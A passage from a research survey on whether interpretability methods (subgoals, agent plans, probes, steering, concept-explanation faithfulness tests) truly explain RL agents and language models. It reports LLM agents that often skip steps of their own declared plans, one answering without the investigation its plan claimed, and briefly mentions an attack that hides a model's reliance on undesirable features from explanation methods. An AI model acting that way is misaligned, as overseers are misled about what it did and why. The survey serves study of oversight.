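*Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also rewards the worker for approaching its subgoal, which gives some reason to expect a connection between the subgoal and the worker's behaviour. But this reward depends on the result, not the method. Jiang and colleagues' worker can put a cyan ball behind a green sphere by moving either object, and someone who read the instruction might have expected only the ball to move.

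The manager learns from the task's reward, so it can learn to choose a subgoal for its side effects. Suppose it sets a square behind a wall as the subgoal. The worker can't get there, but ends up at the door while trying, and the agent goes on to win. The manager may then keep choosing that square. The explanation "it is going to the square behind the wall" would match the manager's output but predict the wrong destination.

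Some training methods reduce this problem by changing the records. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018), if the worker misses its subgoal, the manager learns as though it had chosen the state the worker reached. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* (2024) similarly records the subtask the agent completed instead of the one the manager selected. This helps the manager learn what each subgoal is good for, but it makes the records useless for checking the explanation, because an auditor would conclude that the worker had always followed the manager's instructions.

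### Checking that subgoals matter, and what it costs

Restricting subgoals to words or symbols makes them readable, but someone still has to check that the worker follows them. SDRL partly checks this by measuring each subtask's success rate. If seven subtasks each just met its 90% threshold and succeeded independently, the whole plan would succeed only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of the time. All seven subtasks in the final plan actually reached 100%. Another subtask reached 90% and later fell to zero, so a single measurement early in training would have been misleading.

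A success rate doesn't show that the worker responds to the subgoal. A worker that always walks to the key will succeed every time if the key is the only subgoal the manager sets. Researchers can test for this by changing only the subgoal and checking whether the worker's behaviour changes.

Shu and colleagues ran a test that comes close to this. They trained agents on "Get" tasks in rooms that contained only the block named in the instruction. Both a flat agent and the hierarchical one succeeded nearly every time. When the researchers added other blocks, the flat agent's success rate fell to 29%, while the hierarchical agent's was still 94%. The flat agent had learned to pick up a block but not to use the colour in the instruction, which had never made a difference in training. The hierarchical agent passed the colour to its already-learned "Find" skill. Before the other blocks were added,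 "it is getting the blue block" would have seemed an equally accurate description of both agents.

Readable subgoals can reduce an agent's performance. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The skill may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, even though a policy that controlled each movement could have opened it. Fixed goals can also be restrictive. Lyu and colleagues gave a simulated taxi less and less reward for delivering a passenger, until it could get more reward by only collecting a coupon. An earlier planning system, whose goal was to deliver the passenger, kept delivering. Their own system, SDRL, switched to the coupon because its planner looks for plans with a higher reward instead of a fixed outcome.

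Readable subgoals need not hurt performance. Agents that had them often learned faster than the agents they were compared with, but they needed human help that the others did not. Experts wrote the symbols for SDRL, people decided which skills the Minecraft agent should learn at each stage, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their list of instructions was specific to their problem.

### Do language model agents follow their written plans?

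Agents built on language models can write a plan in ordinary English before they act. The plan lists the subgoals in order, in words people can read without decoding, but it may not explain what the agent goes on to do. In the most common design, the plan is only added to the text the model uses to choose its next action, and the agent can depart from it.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents carry out their own plans. Three language models each wrote a plan and then acted one step at a time, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. A program checked whether each model took all the scorable steps of its plan in the stated order, allowing extra actions in between.

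| Benchmark | Type of task | Runs that kept to the plan, by model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 12–25% |
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a simulation | 22–27% |
| Mind2Web | Using websites | 28–45% |
| WebArena | Using websites | 42–68% |

Agents were less likely to follow longer plans. In ALFWorld, the model Gemma-4-26B kept to 92% of its shortest plans and to none with eight or more steps. Some decline is expected because the test is strict, and an agent can follow most of a plan and still fail it. If an agent had an 85% chance of carrying out each step, it would complete 61% of three-step plans but only 20% of ten-step plans.

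Departing from a plan can also be sensible, as when the maze agent finds the door already open. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) allows for this by having a language model judge whether an agent followed its plan or a revised version of it. But the judge counts a skipped step as a failure even if the final answer is good. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gave its answer without doing the investigation its plan called for. Someone who read only the plan would believe the investigation had taken place.

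Oota and colleagues also tried software that enforces the plan, for example by giving the model one subgoal at a time. This makes the plan a much better guide to what the agent did. Success rose as well, from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the gain may have come from extra attempts, because the version that did best on ALFWorld carries out several plans and keeps the most promising result.

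Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, changed the plan and watched what happened to the behaviour. They analysed 21,120 runs of a bug-fixing agent with four language models. The plan came from the agent's instructions and had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, write a patch and validate it. Their compliance score combines three fractions:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

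Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur. Order is the share that first occur in the right sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent adds kinds of work that the plan doesn't include. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has a coverage of 0.5, an order of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, so its compliance is 0.63. An agent that completes every phase, but reproduces the bug before looking for the code, has a compliance of 0.91.

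Compliance varied between models. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, while Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added other work. Runs that fixed the bug tended to have higher compliance. That alone is weak evidence that following the plan helps, since an easy bug makes both compliance and success more likely. The experiments provide stronger evidence. Removing the plan lowered the success rate, and repeating it every five steps reduced violations and raised the success rate.

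Both studies used small or older models, so the strongest current agents may follow plans more reliably. But even when an agent carries out the phases in its plan, the plan may not be the reason, because agents given no plan fell back on routines from their training that partly matched the standard plan. Deleting a phase from the plan lowered the success rate even for agents that usually skipped that phase, so a plan can also affect an agent's work through steps the agent skips.

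## Can goals and plans be found inside a network without a built-in hierarchy?

An agent without a built-in hierarchy has no explicit record of its subgoals. An observer can infer its goals from its behaviour or search for them in its activations. Behaviour is easier to observe, but several goals often fit it equally well.

### Two goals that predict the same behaviour

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on varied levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end. On those levels, an agent seeking the coin would act the same way as one simply heading right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. This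 is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for.

The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only for the coin. But in the training levels, the agent had no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to head for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

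The agents could also have learned to head for the wall at the end of every level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let agents walk through the wall. All 114 times that an agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right. But the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no detectable difference to them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

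Another of their experiments resembles the DoorKey maze. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an observer could have said that the agent fetched keys to open chests. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

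### Scoring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's intentional stance. They measure how much better an observer can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Their method gives each outcome a utility, which is high if the outcome serves the supposed goal. For a single decision, it predicts that the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to

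e^(β × expected utility of the action)

where β measures how reliably the agent pursues the goal. With n possible actions, the score is

score = average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/n)]

using whichever β predicts best. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads for a piece of cheese 80% of the time. If cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese has −1, the best β is ln 2, which gives the correct prediction of 80%. The score is then

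0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative.

The score measures how much evidence the behaviour provides for a goal, not how strongly the agent pursues it. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid, the best possible agents scored lower for reaching it, because many kinds of behaviour would have done well. The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. For example, an agent that always acts the same way in the same state gets the highest possible score for the trivial goal of taking exactly those actions.

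Such a score also can't separate goals that coincide. On the original CoinRun levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end would score the same. Subgoals cause a similar problem. If an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must score at least as high for tomorrow's outcome as for next week's, even if it pursues tomorrow's outcome only as a means to next week's.

Langosco and colleagues used a related test that compares how likely a path would be for an agent pursuing a goal and for a device following a fixed rule. In a small grid, the test gave an agent that went efficiently to the wrong place a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 6.7% for one that got stuck. The test can therefore distinguish an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal from one that lacks skill. But it relies on behaviour, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying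 a network's internals could identify its goals more reliably when circumstances change.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it can't have copied human concepts from human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used linear probes to look for such concepts in every layer of the main part of the network, at many stages of its training. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games. The concepts included the parts of the score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gives a position, and 116 others they defined themselves. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and on random targets.

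By step 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe on the tenth layer accounted for more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score. Probes often predicted concepts better from the activations than from the board, so the network had partly computed them. Probes also became more accurate from layer to layer at predicting whether the opponent threatened immediate checkmate. This suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead even without the separate program AlphaZero normally uses to search through possible moves.

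The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score included 12 positions that it rated as better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish can leave such captures out of its score because its search will find them, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account.

These probes could find only concepts that somebody had already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new ones in the experiment in which grandmasters learned from puzzles. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. For each candidate concept, they looked for a vector v with few large entries such that, at every step t,

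v · a_t(preferred line) ≥ v · a_t(rejected line)

where a_t is the activation at that step. A vector that satisfies this might represent a reason for preferring the line, or might fit only that position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether positions that showed the concept strongly could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped another 27.1% of the rest because the vectors were not specific enough to AlphaZero's own games.

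Four grandmasters then solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop just to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and planned to retreat the bishop afterwards. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to the retreat square. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before studying AlphaZero's answers, and two of four afterwards.

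Each percentage comes from only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the fourth player's gain amounts to a single puzzle. No comparison group studied other AlphaZero positions, so the players may have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of particular concepts. Schut and colleagues did run a causal test, and strengthening a concept's vector helped the network solve puzzles on that theme. But the test used known strategic themes, so it doesn't show that the new concepts influence AlphaZero's moves.

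### Moving a maze agent's target

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. A simple model used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. It was right in 82.4% of mazes, whereas always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%. The agent's destination therefore depended partly on the layout, and no single goal described its behaviour in every maze.

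About halfway through the network, the activation consists of 128 grids called channels, each roughly matching the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values at the position of the cheese. To test what these channels do, they used an interchange intervention, which replaces part of an activation with the same part from a run on another input. They copied in the 11 channels from a run on a second maze and checked the agent's most likely action where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated. The replacement changed the action in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by encoding the position of the cheese, though they also carry some other information.

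The researchers could also choose a target by hand. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 values to 5.5 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, even past the real cheese. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps along the path to each target. In small mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network probably also tracks the cheese elsewhere in the network, outside those channels. Targets far from the usual route to the top right were harder to reach.

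These edits show that the channels help determine where the agent goes, but a high value could mean "the cheese is here" instead of "go here". Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this vector made the agent seek the cheese less, and the agent often acted as though it couldn't see the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect, which is surprising if it measures how strongly the agent is drawn to cheese. The channels may therefore represent where the cheese is, while the tendency to approach it comes from how later layers respond to that information.

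### A Sokoban agent's plans

In Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning helps. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with no built-in simulator for trying out moves. Its network performs three rounds of computation before each action. They would say the agent was planning only if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on the result.

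The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Probes that used only the activation at that square did far better than probes given the raw board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps.

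The arrows changed as the network computed. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. In several examples, the agent replaced a short but impossible route with a longer one, or assigned a box to a different target. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation. This supports the idea that the agent searches gradually. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes largely from individual examples.

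To test whether the agent acts on these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally choose. For comparison, they also added random vectors of similar length.

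| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked, and their success rates varied widely, so the comparison is most convincing where the gap is large. The 200 levels of each type also came from only 25 designs, which the researchers rotated and reflected.

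The direction edit apparently changed the agent's plan, which the agent then carried out over many moves. Its movements alone don't show this, because the edits might have had a similar effect if the agent merely avoided squares marked "never". But the direction edit covered only the beginning of the long route, and in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows then followed the rest of it. The agent also began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once its arrows had become accurate during training.

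### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Lindsey and others found that Claude Haiku 3.5 begins finding a rhyme before it writes the line that needs one, although a model that writes one token at a time could in principle wait until the end of the line. They gave it the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". By the end of the first line, its activations already represented possible rhymes for the second, such as "rabbit".

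Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder. At the line break, the autoencoder's explanation described a verse that would end in "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then steered the model as in the experiment with rewards and penalties, but only at the line break.

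With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. One result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may also be spread over several tokens or matter more in another layer.

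The edit at the line break came several words before the rhyme, so it did more than insert the next word. But neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it". A writer with a new plan for the couplet would look for another word that fits, whereas the steered model often produced couplets that didn't rhyme. The experiment therefore shows that the activation at the line break influences the last word, but it is weaker evidence that the model reworks its plan to suit a new ending.

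### Subgoals in a model that predicts actions

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for subgoals in models that learned mainly by predicting other agents' next actions from recordings. The agents had to visit coloured locations in a certain order while avoiding walls. One set of recordings came from a grid, and another from a simulated four-legged robot whose joints the agent had to control. The recordings contained no rewards or subgoal labels.

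In the grid, a linear probe could decode the other agent's current subgoal from the model's activations. The probe's confidence in the correct subgoal grew as the agent moved, because the first few steps usually fit several destinations.

The researchers then tested whether they could use these subgoals to control the model. For each subgoal g, they trained a matrix U_g that changes the activation a at one layer:

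a ← a + U_g a

In ordinary steering, the added vector is usually fixed, but here it depends on the current activation, so one matrix can guide the model all the way to a location. With the matrix for "blue" in place, for example, the model generates the movements that lead to the blue location. By switching matrices in the right order, the researchers could make the models complete tasks longer than those in training and visit the locations in new orders.

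This still required someone to label the subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the metacontroller, to find them by itself. It reads the activations and generates a code z, from which it computes the matrix. During training, it sees the entire recording, including the future, and learns codes that help the unchanged base model predict the recorded actions. A penalty limits how much information the codes can carry. At each step, the metacontroller proposes a new code z_new and mixes it with the old one:

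z ← β z_new + (1 − β) z

If the old code is 0.2 and the proposed one is 0.9, a β of 0.05 gives 0.235, which hardly changes what the model does. A β of 0.95 gives 0.865, which is nearly a complete switch. After training, β stayed near 0 and jumped towards 1 when the recorded agent changed subgoals, although nothing in the training directly required values close to 0 or 1. The codes also kept their meanings, such as "go to blue", in new layouts.

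A code and its switching rule work much like an option. When the researchers trained the base model and the metacontroller together, β jumped only once for most settings of the penalty, at the beginning, so a single code covered the whole journey. This resembles the collapse that occurs when agents learn options from rewards alone. The result also suggests that the useful subgoals came from what the base model had already learned.

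The researchers trained a policy to choose codes for new tasks that gave a single reward at the end. The policy chose a code, the base model turned it into movements, and the policy chose again when β signalled a switch. This method reached a high success rate, while none of the comparison methods learned the tasks within a million episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same base model failed because random variations in its individual actions completed a task only about once in a million attempts.

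The recorded agents pursued one subgoal after another, so inferring the current subgoal was a good way to predict their actions. Other training data, such as ordinary text, may not have such a clear structure. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution about the size of the advantage because they tested the method only in simple, controlled environments.

### What distinguishes a plan from a correlate

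Probes can mislead researchers in the same way that watching the agent can. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the end of the level, so a probe for the coin's position would also succeed on a network that represented only the end of the level. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their chess probes can't distinguish a concept from something that regularly accompanies it. Researchers therefore have to test probes, like agents, in situations where one occurs without the other.

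Kobayashi and colleagues could read the subgoal from the middle of the network to its last layer, but their matrices controlled the model best near the middle. They suggest that the later layers gradually convert the subgoal into the next movement. The layer where a probe reads the subgoal most accurately may therefore be a poor place to change it.

A causal effect is necessary but not sufficient evidence of a plan. Pushing an activation towards "turn left" also changes behaviour, and that need not involve a plan. Changing an activation that represents a plan should alter a whole series of later actions to suit the new aim. The Sokoban agent meets this standard better than the rhyming model, because it completes the puzzle by the new route. A plan should also change when circumstances do. Bush and colleagues give examples of the agent adapting its routes when walls appear or disappear during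 a level. For the agent in the DoorKey maze, the equivalent would be a representation of "fetch the key" that fades once somebody opens the door.

It can be hard to change one concept without changing others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a chess queen that shields its king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so no legal position changes only the threat to the queen. Researchers can edit the network's activations instead, but this may produce a combination that never occurs in play, and the network's response may reveal little about how it normally works. The Sokoban study used random vectors of the same length as a comparison, which helps show whether any large disturbance would have had the same effect. Mini and colleagues copied activations from another real input, which ensures that the network normally produces each part, although the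 combination may still be new.

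## Do concept explanations reproduce what the model outputs?

If an explanation ranks concepts by importance, removing the top concept should change the model's output more than removing the bottom one. The concepts together should also be enough to work out the output. Researchers test explanations against outputs in several ways, but a poor explanation can pass each test.

### Removing concepts in order of importance

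In a deletion test, researchers remove an explanation's concepts one at a time, starting with the most important, and measure how quickly the model's accuracy or class score falls. They treat a fast fall as a sign of faithfulness. *FACE* (2025) measures the speed of the fall by the area above the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average loss. If accuracy falls from 100% to 40% after the first deletion and to 10% after the second, the average loss is 75 points. If deleting the same two concepts in the opposite order gives 80% and then 10%, the average loss is 55 points, so the first ranking scores better.

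Removing almost anything can harm a model, so a deletion test needs a comparison. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), removing the top concepts lowered accuracy on bird photographs from 76.46% to 7.58%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts that had supported the prediction lowered it to 27.24%. The ranking of concepts therefore accounts for about 20 of the 69 percentage points lost.

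Parchami-Araghi and colleagues add that deletion scores are comparable only between rankings of the same concepts in the same layer. A method that packs most of the information into a few concepts will lose accuracy quickly, regardless of how well it ranks them. This weakens Akash and colleagues' comparison of ICE, CRAFT, FACE and LAD, since each method had its own concepts.

Researchers also disagree about how to delete a concept. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) found a different procedure in almost every paper they reviewed. ACE paints the relevant pixels grey, while MCD fills them in with plausible surroundings. CRAFT sets the concept's strength to zero and rebuilds the activation, and CDISCO sets some of the network's weights to zero. None of these reliably removes one concept and nothing else. For example, a grey patch over a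 zebra's stripes also hides the colour of its coat. Removing a concept from text can also change what the remaining words mean, as *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) points out. Deleting the diagnosis from a medical note, for instance, leaves the "it" in "it has got worse" with nothing to refer to.

The altered input may also be unlike anything the model saw in training. No zebra in the training photographs had a grey hole in its side, so the network's response to such an image may reveal little about how it handles ordinary zebras. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack that exploits this weakness by changing how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs, which hides its dependence on undesirable features from explanation methods that use such inputs.

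*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two attempts to fix this. ROAR retrains the model on the altered inputs so they are no longer unfamiliar, but the test then measures a different model from the one being explained. ROAD avoids retraining by filling the gaps with estimated values. Its developers also showed that the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class, as when a zebra-shaped hole strongly suggests that the picture showed a zebra.

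Another approach is to leave the input unchanged and subtract the concept's contribution from the score. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) does this with an explanation whose contributions add up to a class score. If the total is 3.5 and the top concept contributes 2, deleting that concept leaves 1.5. This drop can't show that the explanation is wrong, because it follows from the explanation's own arithmetic and the original model isn't run on anything new.

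### Recomputing the output from the explanation

A surrogate test leaves the input unchanged and uses a function, called a surrogate, to compute the output from the explanation alone. The more closely the surrogate's output matches the model's, the more faithful the explanation is. ICE and ConceptSHAP (Yeh et al.) already came with surrogates, which rebuild the activation and run the rest of the network on it.

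Kumar and Ahuja object that these surrogates do work that a person reading the explanation can't do. They also ignore the importance scores that the reader sees, and they check only one class per picture. Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses a weighted sum:

ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁cᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂cᵢ₂ + … + αᵢₖcᵢₖ

Here ŷᵢ is the recomputed score for class i, each c is how strongly one of that class's concepts appears in the picture, and each α is that concept's importance. The sum has the same form as the last layer of a typical classifier, which multiplies the activation by a list of weights for each class.

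SURF measures two errors. The first is the average difference between the real and recomputed scores over all classes. The second converts the scores to probabilities and compares those:

probability error = average of ½(|p₁ − p̂₁| + |p₂ − p̂₂| + … )

Suppose the network gives zebra, horse and tiger probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The error is ½(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.3, so 30% of the surrogate's probability would have to move to other classes to match the network. Comparing only the top class would show no error, since zebra is the most probable class in both.

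To check the measures themselves, Kumar and Ahuja constructed explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The perfect one consisted of the last layer's own weights, split into directions and importances. They then randomised the importances, and finally the directions as well. A good measure should find no error at first and more error at each step. These are the probability errors for a network that classifies photographs of objects:

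| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's surrogate | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE's surrogate | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's surrogate could not detect the random importances because it never uses them. ConceptSHAP's surrogate gave the completely random explanation the best score of the three. It has about a million adjustable numbers, so it can probably learn to predict well from meaningless concepts, as the classifiers in post hoc concept bottleneck models did. A version with a different training loss gave 0.883 in all three cases. SURF gave the expected results, but its score of zero was guaranteed because its formula matches the layer that supplied the perfect explanation. The check is therefore stronger evidence against the older measures than for SURF.

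Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare methods that discover concepts, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Score error | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD (a variant of MCD) | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
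| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Four methods almost always chose the network's top class, but their probabilities were often far from the network's. They also put the classes in the wrong order. The rank correlation with the network's scores was at most 0.366, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a separate task, estimating a person's age from a photograph, the estimates from the sparse autoencoder's explanations differed from the model's by 3.67 years on average, and those from CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

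Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. In their 2025 preprint, MCD had been an exception, with a probability error of 0.079, compared with 0.844 for CRAFT. ICE's error also rose between the versions, from 0.438 to 0.628, so the values seem to depend heavily on the set-up. The ranking is more stable, and of the five methods in both versions, MCD came first, ICE second and CDISCO last each time.

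One likely reason for the errors is that most methods find each class's concepts using only pictures of that class. To recompute every score for a zebra photograph, SURF also needs the strengths of the concepts for chairs and pianos, which the explanation method never fitted to zebras. An explanation that gets these other scores wrong can't explain why the network chose zebra over horse, though someone who only wants to know what raised the zebra score may consider this test too strict. Adding concepts often didn't help, and only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number grew.

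An explanation with a low SURF error contains enough information to compute the output by a simple sum. It may still be unreadable. For example, the last layer's weights get a perfect score but explain nothing to most people. SURF also covers only the last layer, where the weighted sum is appropriate, and doesn't test how the network computed the activation that SURF starts from.

### Changing one concept in a text

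A third kind of test compares an explanation with how the model's output changes when one concept in a realistic input changes. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) asked online workers to rewrite restaurant reviews so that only one aspect changed (food, service, noise or ambiance). For example, a worker might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint without changing the remark about a rude waiter. The dataset grew from 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts. Five other workers labelled each text, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

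The effect of a concept on a model is then

effect = output for the edited review − output for the original review

Suppose a model gives a review an 80% probability of being positive, and this falls to 30% when the review is edited to describe the food as bad. The effect of the edit is −0.5, so an explanation method that predicted −0.2 has an error of 0.3. Abraham and colleagues applied this approach to BERT, a language model they had trained to predict star ratings. Changing the description of the food from bad to good raised the model's prediction by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in human ratings.

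They compared six methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, with a simple baseline. To predict how bad food would change the model's output for a review, the baseline finds a real review with bad food and similar ratings for the other aspects, then subtracts the model's output for the first review from its output for the second. No method clearly beat the baseline, and only two matched it on any measure of error. The comparison was not entirely fair to TCAV and ConceptSHAP, which didn't receive the direction of the change or the labels for the other aspects. Even so, a similar review would have been more useful than their scores for learning how a concept affects this model.

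In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a successor to CEBaB because its reviews are short, involve only four concepts and rely on people's guesses about how a changed review would read. They wrote rules for how concepts influence one another in job applications, descriptions of symptoms, and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. In the job applications, for example, gender affects education and work experience. To create a pair of texts, they changed one concept, used the rules to update everything that depends on it, and had GPT-4o write both texts from the same outline and personal details.

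The two benchmarks therefore measure different effects, and an explanation could be right about one but wrong about the other. Editing a CV by hand to change only the applicant's gender shows the direct effect of gender on the model's output. In LIBERTy, changing the gender may also change the applicant's education, so the measured effect includes gender's indirect influence.

Toker and colleagues also measured how often a method correctly predicts which of two changes has the larger effect on an output. Guessing would be right about half the time. Some of the average results were:

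| Method | Error in the effect | Order correct |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text, using a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Find a text with matching concepts (CEBaB's baseline) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Have a language model edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The erasure result covers only the symptom descriptions and open-weight models. Editing by a language model beat matching on CEBaB but did much worse on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating the human edits in CEBaB, which is different from predicting how a text would change under a set of causal rules. LIBERTy's texts come from a language model and invented rules, so a method that does well on them may do less well in real applications.

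A method that does well on either benchmark can predict how the tested concepts affect the model's output on that kind of text. Its score doesn't show how the model produces those effects, and the best methods here hardly use the explained model's internals.

Researchers can also test the concept scores themselves by changing the input. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) audits systems that detect blood vessels, lesions and other features in photographs of the retina. The researchers altered regions of an image and recorded how each concept's score changed. They then trained a separate model to predict those changes from the regions altered, giving more weight to images closer to the original. Finally, they assessed whether the score depends on the right part of the image, how well the separate model fits, whether altering the supposedly important regions affects the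 score, and whether the results are stable and consistent.

Mollapour and colleagues compared concepts from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, with concepts from a vision-language model, which connects images and text. MedSAM was better at locating concepts, and the separate model accounted for up to 85% of the variance in its scores. The vision-language model did better on faithfulness for blood vessels and was more stable when images contained certain flaws, so no single score would have captured the difference between them.

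The audit can expose a "blood vessel" score that depends on the edge of the photograph, much like a "leg colour" score that depends on a bird's head. But a good fit only means that the score responds predictably to the alterations, which could also be true of a detector that always relied on the wrong part of the image. The audit also doesn't test whether a diagnosis depends on the concept.

### Scrambling the network

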